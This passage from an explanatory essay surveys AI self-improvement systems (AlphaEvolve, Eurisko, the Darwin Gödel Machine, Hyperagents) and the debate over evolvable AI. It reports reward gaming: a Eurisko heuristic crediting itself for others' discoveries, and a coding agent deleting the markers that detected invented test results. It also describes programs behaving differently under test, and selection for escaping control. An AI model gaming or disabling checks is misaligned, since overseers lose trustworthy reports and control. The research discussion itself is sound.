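Feedback may also be stronger across an industry than within any one company. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further research becomes harder. If companies share their improvements, the industry can pass the threshold where feedback outweighs this growing difficulty, even if no company does so alone. This fits Drexler's picture of many tools improving one another. The model also implies that the industry could pass the threshold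 before any acceleration is visible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself", since shortages of computing, energy or data may limit it.

### How much does evolution contribute?

On both the matrix problem and the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve's success depended on its archive and selection as well as its language models. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time, so that no improvement carried over to the next attempt, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse with the same amount of computing. It also did worse with only a small language model.

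*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Random sampling uses the language model to generate many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few generations. It uses scores only to choose the final program.

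One study compared ShinkaEvolve with sequential and random sampling on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models throughout and a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and random sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Because of the cost, the study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

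Beck, Ogren and Kobren at Oracle tested a method between these extremes. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), they ask a language model for 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far. The best of the new programs becomes the parent of the next round if it is at least as good as the current parent. The method stores no other programs and doesn't combine parents. They tried it on three problems with three freely available models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

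| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | Hill Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
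| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 | not tested |

Hill Sampling found its circle packing in under five hours on eight graphics processors, after about 7,000 model outputs. Beck and colleagues call the packing a new record among published methods, though it beat the previous one only in the eighth decimal place. On the overlap problem, Hill Sampling took 12 hours and about 36,000 outputs to beat AlphaEvolve slightly. On the problem about sets, its result stayed well below AlphaEvolve's.

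The two teams agree that complicated archives are often unnecessary, but they disagree about how far to simplify. Gideoni and colleagues found that even methods without selection were competitive. Beck and colleagues object that those methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. In their own tests, building on the best program clearly beat repeated sampling on circles and gave the best single result on the overlap problem. On sets, it made no significant difference, and random sampling in Gideoni and colleagues' study scored higher than Hill Sampling, though with a stronger language model.

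Their results also differ on whether hints from experts help. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes hints such as placing circles of different sizes in the corners and along the edges. It found the best known packing in all three of Gideoni's runs with these hints and in one of three without them. Beck and colleagues removed the starting program and the hints from their version of the problem and reached the same best score. On the overlap problem, however, removing the starting program made their results much worse.

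In a third study, *The Little Scientist*, the independent researcher Smith (2026) built an AI "scientist" that formed hypotheses, made predictions and compared them with experiments. It wrote a good program for finding patterns in DNA. Smith then tested ten versions of the system against repeated sampling from the same language model. Seven failed to beat repeated sampling, and the full system did worse at seven to eight times the cost. A minimal version that saw only the problem and its last attempt did best. Smith concludes that such research amounts to "sampling, selection, and remixing" of what the model learned in training. This is one study of one kind of problem, but the version that did best resembles Hill Sampling.

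More complicated systems may still do better on other problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems under matched conditions. None of the methods with smaller budgets came close to AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres, although the difference in budget may explain that. Beck and colleagues' results and AlphaEvolve's own tests suggest that building on earlier successes helps on at least some problems. The evidence that elaborate archives or recombining several parents helps is much weaker.

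Gideoni and colleagues found that reformulating a problem could help more than changing the search method. On one problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The people who set up these searches choose the formulation, and the programs can't change it.

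### Does a language model count as general intelligence?

AlphaEvolve does not meet the strong reading of "without general intelligence", because people choose its problems and write its evaluators. The weak reading allows human help, so AlphaEvolve meets it as long as the language model is not itself an artificial general intelligence.

One can argue that the language model is close enough to general intelligence to disqualify AlphaEvolve as an example of progress without it. The same models suggest changes to mathematics, chip designs, databases and delivery routes, which no mutation operator in genetic programming could do. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* attributes their creative edits to the code, research and mathematics they were trained on. Every mutation therefore draws on recorded knowledge from many fields. AlphaEvolve also improves as its models do, so if progress speeds up,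 increasingly general AI may be the cause.

The opposite argument is that a model can have broad knowledge without being able to do most of what a person can do. AlphaEvolve uses its models only to propose edits, and it can tolerate many bad ones because the evaluator rejects them. The models don't decide which problems are worth solving, and they learn from a run only through what appears in the prompt. Hill Sampling matched some of AlphaEvolve's results with models that few people would call generally intelligent.

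People also do more of the thinking than the automatic cycle suggests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that setting up most of the mathematical experiments took only hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve, describes significant effort over many months to find hidden constraints and scores that led the system to valid solutions. Beck and colleagues had to strengthen their evaluators after programs scored well without solving the problem, much as some evolved oscillator circuits had done.

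The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve fits the weak reading better than the claim that general AI did the work. Its models had broad knowledge, but they depended on people for the goals, the tests and the form of the problem. The weak reading is harder to defend for the Gemini 4 teams, whose agents developed ideas, proved them and discussed them with one another. It will no longer apply if future agents can also choose the problems and write reliable tests.

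## Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine, programs that rewrite their own methods

AlphaEvolve can rewrite the programs that people give it, but its own search code stays fixed during a run. Other programs edit their own search methods. In the early 1980s, Eurisko changed the rules of thumb that guided it. Since 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors have edited the code they use for editing. If Yudkowsky is right that self-redesign makes growth far steeper, such programs should improve faster as they get better at improving themselves.

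### Eurisko's rules about rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, first wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics. AM started with basic concepts of set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to try next and judging the results. It discovered arithmetic but couldn't discover new heuristics. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to discover heuristics as well.

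Eurisko stores each idea as a record with labelled slots (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). A heuristic's record has slots for its conditions, actions and "Worth", a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflects how useful it has been. Because heuristics have the same form as other ideas, a heuristic for changing ideas can also change heuristics.

One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in H12's first test of relevance. The new version passed this test much more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each some chance of being followed, and recorded how they performed. One surviving rule changed how Eurisko would edit its heuristics in future by prohibiting it from replacing "and" with "or" in their conditions.

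Heuristics could also guide mutations that had been random. In a simulation of evolving animals, Eurisko recorded which changes occurred together in successful offspring and then made those changes together more often. One animal gained thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports rapid progress with the heuristics and almost none with random mutation, though he gives no figures.

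When Eurisko studied mathematics, it spent about a quarter of its time on self-redesign, trying to create new heuristics and new kinds of slot. It would have had to work a third faster the rest of the time to get as much ordinary work done. In about 500 hours, it found 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat doesn't estimate whether these discoveries made up for the time spent.

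### Winning a war game

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships.

Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into candidate design rules and tested them in further battles. The rules that survived limited which changes it tried next. At first the changes were random, but Eurisko gradually built rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

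Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody on the project had played the game before. Most rivals brought about 20 big ships with huge guns, while Eurisko's 96 ships were mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left to the enemy's 15 after the first exchange of fire, and 46 to the enemy's one after the fourth.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave each one 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

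The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to close the loopholes, and Eurisko won again with fast, unarmoured ships. Some of its general heuristics still worked. One recommended choosing a nearly extreme value, and it quickly led to a ship that was important to the second win. So a rule from one search helped the next, although there was no comparison run without it.

Lenat also took part in the search. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Because a person supplied much of the judgement, Eurisko meets only the weak reading of "without general intelligence".

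### A rule that took credit for others' work

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it run. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Other heuristics could exploit the scoring in similar ways. They had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could also have altered any safeguard against this. Lenat eventually blocked their access to a small part of the code. He had also stored the main control loop in a form that Eurisko could edit, but its edits to the loop always caused bugs.

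Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic the machine had created. It was one of the first deleted under its own rule, which ended the problem.

### Why AM's progress faded

Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its original heuristics had suited its starting material unusually well.

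AM stored each mathematical idea as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. For example, its definition of a set of sets was roughly "this is a set, and so is everything in it". Replacing "set" with "list" gave a list of lists, also a sensible idea. Small changes to the code often produced meaningful mathematics. But as AM built new ideas on old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and similar changes rarely produced anything useful.

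When Lenat first tried to make heuristics modify one another, each had a condition and an action that could run to more than a page of code, and the results were terrible. He then split each heuristic into many specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and changes began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, and it could create some of these slots itself.

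Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, also stresses the close match between how a program represents concepts and what those concepts mean. Thomas Ray faced a similar problem when designing Tierra's instructions so that random changes would not ruin most programs. A program that redesigns itself may therefore have to keep changing both its methods and the language used to express them.

This explains why AM slowed down, but it doesn't show whether Eurisko did too. Lenat describes what Eurisko discovered in eight fields, but he doesn't track how its rate of discovery changed as its heuristics improved. Haase notes that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

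### The Gödel machine's demand for proof

Eurisko tried changes and kept or removed them based on how well they worked. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the Gödel machine changes its own code only when its search finds a proof that the change would increase its expected utility, meaning the average success it can expect by a given measure.

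If the assumptions behind the proof are correct, this rules out changes like H59, which raise a heuristic's score without making the program more successful. But the proof is almost never available. For example, to prove that adding a tool for running software tests would help, an AI coding program would have to work out how its language model would use the tool on tasks it hasn't yet seen. The tool might help with one project but confuse the model on another.

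Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore use a program that makes a change and tests the result instead of relying on proof. Testing is much easier, but a test covers only some tasks, and a change can pass by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The program evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions, tools and a way of working. The agents edit this code, while the language model stays fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one that ran commands and one that could display or overwrite only whole files.

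Each round works like this:

1. The program chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it faces 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents face another 140.
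5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Step 3 is where improvements could build on one another. An agent with better editing tools should solve more programming tasks and also make better changes to itself.

To choose parents, the program gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of working offspring it has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights.

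| Share of tasks solved | Working offspring | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent with no offspring that solves 30% of tasks is thus slightly more likely to become a parent than one that solves 50% but already has four working offspring. Even weak agents have some chance of being chosen.

### What it gained

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two standard sets of tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set.

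An open-source agent that was designed by people and used the same language model scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. Those tasks came from only three software projects, so the result is weaker evidence about programming in general than one might expect from the benchmark's size.

The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents, so that line of descent depended on keeping agents that scored lower.

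To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared it with three simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | about $22,000 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | about $10,000 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | about $10,000 |
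| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

When the first agent made every edit, scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. About three-fifths of the improvement therefore did not require agents to become better editors. The rest apparently came from self-editing, but each round of testing was noisy, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

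The archive made a larger difference. Without it, the program had to continue from its latest working agent, even after a bad edit. A version that always chose the best agent avoided that problem but still scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. Simple methods that built only on the best program did well against AlphaEvolve on some problems. An archive may matter more when programs edit themselves, because a bad edit can also damage a program's ability to make the next edit.

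Many of the improvements carried over to other language models. An agent that had evolved with an older version of Claude solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The benefit almost disappeared on Polyglot, where an agent that had evolved with o3-mini scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent.

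### Better scores without solving the problem

Another experiment addressed a fault in the Claude model that the agents used. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not, and invented the result. Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this. To detect invented results, they added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked whether the model had copied those markers into its own text.

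One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by removing some of the invented results. Another reached a perfect score after two edits in its line of descent, but without fixing the underlying fault. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect anything wrong.

The code for the check was normally hidden from the agents. When they could see it, they gamed the check more often. But in the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 could see the benchmark's private tests while suggesting improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' changes by hand and found no sign of answers written into the code.

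The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language models, its benchmark, the separate step that proposed improvements, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Zhang and colleagues left the selection rules fixed to save computation. Testing one new agent requires running it on a set of programming tasks, but testing a new selection rule could take a whole run of 80 agents.

### Huxley and Mendel

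Two later systems search through agents more productively, although people made the changes to the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, this measure is meant to approximate the Gödel machine's ideal of judging a change by its long-term value.

Suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks, but its descendants solve only five of 40. Agent B solves four of ten, and its descendants solve 30 of 40. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, because B and its descendants have solved 34 of 50 tasks, compared with 11 of 50 for A and its descendants. This resembles the selection among lineages that built a mutable repeat in Barnett's bacteria, because it rewards agents for what their descendants can do. But it still measures success at programming, not how quickly a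 lineage is improving.

The system also makes a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. Otherwise, it tests the existing agents further. With a power of one half, the archive grows to about 10 agents after 100 tests and about 20 after 400. This keeps it from filling with agents that have had little testing.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this approach and gave agents more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one failure at a time. In theirs, an agent can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent. In the second case, it tries to work out what the other agent did differently and adapts the idea rather than copying the code.

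Comparing failed tasks can help an editor find the faulty part of an agent. Suppose a failed task depends on six parts and one of them is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues proved a more general version and tested it in simulations. But the simulation results depend on how much they assumed comparisons would improve fault-finding, so they don't show how much real agents gain.

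In an experiment with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small language model, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved code scored 96.9% when run with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though part of that score must come from the stronger model. The gain with Qwen isn't directly comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because the two systems used different language models and starting agents.

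Other systems differ in when they edit themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while it works on a programming problem rather than between generations.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent which gets better at its task also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible when the task is programming, but an agent would not learn to edit code by learning to write better poetry.

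*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes both the task agent and itself. The meta agent also selects what to improve, which the earlier system left to a fixed procedure. During the runs, meta agents developed ways to store earlier results and track performance.

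On Polyglot, the new system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers also tried it on two other tasks. In one, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted AI research papers. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the scores from which a simulated four-legged robot learns how to move. The agents practised on walking forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores from five runs of 100 rounds:

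| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The difference between Hyperagents and the version that people adapted was not statistically significant. Hyperagents reached a similar level without that human work, which is still useful.

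The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. Random guesses would have got some decisions right, but the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. On the robot task, where the starting agent sometimes succeeded, the version with a fixed meta agent achieved about half the gain.

Hyperagents still can't change the language models or the tests. The selection rule was also fixed in the main experiments, but Zhang and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which the system could edit it.

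### Did improvement get faster?

The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at producing working agents. Of the agents it generated on SWE-bench, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. This is good evidence that agents with better tools made fewer damaging edits. But the percentages are averages over a whole run, so they don't show whether the agents kept getting better at editing or improved once and then stopped.

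The scores don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that gains levelled off quickly when the first agent made every edit, while the full system kept improving. They don't calculate whether the full system's rate of improvement rose, and they leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. The full system also cost more per percentage point gained on SWE-bench, about $730 compared with about $530 for the version in which the first agent made every edit. The comparison is a little unfair to the full system, because the later points may have been harder to gain and the other version might never have reached them.

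Even a steepening curve would be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues model an agent that solves a task only if every part the task needs works. Suppose an agent has 20 parts, ten of them faulty, and each task needs four parts chosen independently. The agent solves (10/20)^4, or about 6%, of tasks. Repairing five parts raises this to 32%, and repairing the other five raises it to 100%. The second five repairs add far more to the score than the first five, although the agent has not become faster at making repairs.

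Benchmark scores also can't go above 100%. An agent that already solves 93.3% of the tasks can gain only 6.7 more points, so its score must level off even if the agent is still getting better at editing itself. A fair test needs to measure how well agents improve other agents.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised such a test. They kept a meta agent fixed, gave it a simple task agent and let it produce up to 50 new ones, then measured how much better the best one performed than the original. The task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, was new to the meta agents.

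The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, and agents from earlier runs of the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did little better. Meta agents that had developed in Hyperagents runs on paper decisions and robot rewards produced large gains. Further comparisons showed that nearly all of the benefit came from these meta agents, not the task agents transferred with them.

This is the strongest evidence so far that self-editing can make later self-editing better, because the improvement carried over to a different field. But the starting task agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A meta agent that had learned to fix this kind of problem would have a large advantage, even if it had learned little else about making good agents.

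A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether editing skill improved once or keeps improving. As with AlphaEvolve's savings, progress soon levels off if each gain is much smaller than the last. Zhang and colleagues report that improvements from one run can build on those from another, but they state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The fixed language models may limit how much self-editing can achieve. On the full Polyglot benchmark, 80 rounds of evolution raised the score of the agent using o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Switching the unmodified starting agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score slightly more, to 32.0%. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the starting agent no such advantage, and the evolved tools helped much more.

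Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest that future agents could rewrite the code that trains their language models. This would let agents change the largest part of the system that is now fixed, but each test might then require training a new model, which takes far more computation than running a few dozen programming tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the weak reading for the same reason as AlphaEvolve. But if agents learned to train much more general models, they could speed up their own progress and no longer be an example of progress without general intelligence.

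## Evolvable AI beyond human selection

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but people choose the tests that decide which versions survive. In April 2026, three researchers warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems may soon evolve without people choosing what survives. The three are Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, one of the two biologists who described the major transitions in evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution".

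A component might be an agent's prompt, one of its tools, or an adapter (a small add-on that changes how a trained model behaves). Learning rules determine how a system changes with experience. Deployment conditions include where the system runs and what it is allowed to do there.

Natural selection would work on such parts much as it does on genes. Suppose agents keep notes and pass them on to their copies. If some notes help an agent get more computer time, and agents with more computer time make more copies, those notes will become common. This can happen even if the agents are less capable than people.

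AI systems already evolve in a loose sense. The biologist Rob Brooks points out in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that people copy models, that models differ, and that people reuse the ones that perform well. The same is true of bicycle designs, so Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings by who does the selecting.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In a breeder setting, people decide what counts as success and control which systems get copied. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve instructions for language models, and AutoML-Zero rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs built from simple mathematical operations.

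In an ecosystem setting, nobody chooses the goal, and the variants that persist and spread become common. Müller and colleagues expect selfish behaviour by default there, as in Tierra, where parasites evolved although no one rewarded them.

The PNAS paper describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem because it improves its agents' coding ability as well as their test scores. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people set the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He seems right by the paper's definition, since an agent that improves its editing tools still leaves no descendants unless the program chooses it as a parent.

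### Borrowing finished parts

Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from another lineage, and Müller and colleagues argue that AI could similarly take up existing software. A language model could predict which abilities would help it survive and copy itself, then find code that provides them.

Suppose survival requires solutions to ten problems, and a lineage needs 1,000 generations to solve each one. A single lineage solving them one at a time would need 10,000 generations. Ten lineages that each solved a different problem and then exchanged their solutions would need little more than 1,000.

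AI systems could also pass on what they learn. An agent can save an improvement in the files it uses to make copies of itself, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gained from his work. People already merge parts of separately trained models, which could give a new system useful changes from two lineages.

In such a process, language models' edits would supply the variation, and the archive would include much of the world's public software. This could make evolution far faster than it is with random mutation. However, because people wrote most of that software, a lineage that adopts existing modules can quickly catch up with human technology, but must combine them into something new or invent its own to go further.

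### Harm without general intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve towards greater complexity may be a more important milestone than AGI, and that evolvable AI could become dangerous first. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* includes one of their examples, the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite being vastly simpler than they are. They add that people and AI systems use the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need.

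The rabies example supports the claim that harm doesn't require superior intelligence, since the virus has only five genes. But the virus has exploited mammals for thousands of years without producing a stream of new inventions, so the example doesn't support runaway technological change.

Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistance. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has an inherited feature that gives it a 50% chance of surviving a purge, while the other copies have a 1% chance. Each purge then multiplies the ratio of copies with the feature to copies without it by 50. If all survivors reproduce at the same rate, the feature's share rises from 0.1% to 4.8% after one purge, 71% after two and 99% after three. They conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be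 complete.

### A domesticated species

The argument over whether AI evolution is Darwinian began before the PNAS paper. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over people, because competition among companies already exposes them to Darwinian pressures. Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, replied in *The Selfish Machine*. According to its abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the more that intelligent agents direct evolution, the less Darwinian it becomes. They compare AI to a domesticated species and argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish systems, because companies, customers and regulators want obedient and helpful ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be very dangerous if it went "feral" and reproduced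 without human supervision.

Müller and colleagues find the comparison falsely reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or evade their control. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess computers far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. Chess computers do show that skill can increase without any drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that writes code and operates computers can affect far more, possibly including its own copying.

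They also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that when so many people do this, the process is closer to ecology than to animal husbandry. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour whatever holds users' attention, and criminals may select for offensive ability. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, often without a conscious plan, and that different preferences pull a species in different directions. In his view, a criminal who trains a harmful model is a malicious breeder, and the resulting harm comes from human intentions.

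Boudry's distinction is clear when a person deliberately chooses a model, but less clear when software automatically promotes whichever chatbot keeps people talking longest. Users' behavior still determines which chatbot is promoted, but perhaps nobody wanted the flattery that kept them talking. This case lies somewhere between a breeder setting and an ecosystem.

Boudry also denies that deceptive behaviour in current models is a product of natural selection. That would require deception to be heritable and deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. But if companies miss some deception, the argument about antibiotics applies here too, and retraining could leave behind the kinds that are hardest to detect.

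### Decades of computer viruses

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. Some change their own code to avoid detection. A new virus can gain a temporary advantage, but defenders have always caught up long before it infected every computer, and decades of this contest have not led to catastrophe. He expects a similar arms race if AI systems go feral, with domesticated AI helping to hunt them down.

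Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, under constant pressure from defenders, without becoming a source of runaway innovation. Those that change their own code usually alter its appearance but not its function, and people write the versions with new abilities. Viruses that used a language model might write such versions themselves, so we can't infer from past viruses that defenders would manage these equally well.

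Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This may hold for feral AI while it depends on people to supply electricity and repair computers. It would be less reassuring if AI could maintain itself, because it could then compete with people for resources without depending on them. The PNAS paper gives the example of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and, without any harmful intention, made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life.

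### The reply of July 2026

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism alongside *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). *Reply to Boudry* invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, it argues that regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

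They also argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row.

Evolved programs can also behave differently when they are being tested. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, used a digital soup like that of Cicala and colleagues and gave each program a calculation test. Under constraints modelled on metabolism, programs more often evolved to stop early during the test but bypass the stop when they had a chance to copy themselves. The programs did not intend to deceive anyone, but observing them only during the test would have been misleading.

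In discussing how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They acknowledge that this ability "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it could lead to an ecosystem.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that the precautionary principle neglects the benefits people lose when they reject a technology. He argues that opponents of nuclear power, for example, prolonged deadly air pollution from fossil fuels. He agrees that developers may have to judge AI by its behaviour, but notes that breeders judged animals this way for millennia without understanding genetics. He says that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That describes how companies deploy models today, but it would change if agents could arrange their own copying.

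Boudry expects selfish drives to emerge only after thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection. At one generation an hour, 10,000 generations would take about 14 months and a million would take 114 years. If language models made the changes in each generation, far fewer generations might be enough, but nobody has measured how many. Both sides of the dispute want to prevent the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

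### Evidence of evolution in the wild

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can measure it. They propose checking every AI agent, together with its tools and surroundings, for five properties:
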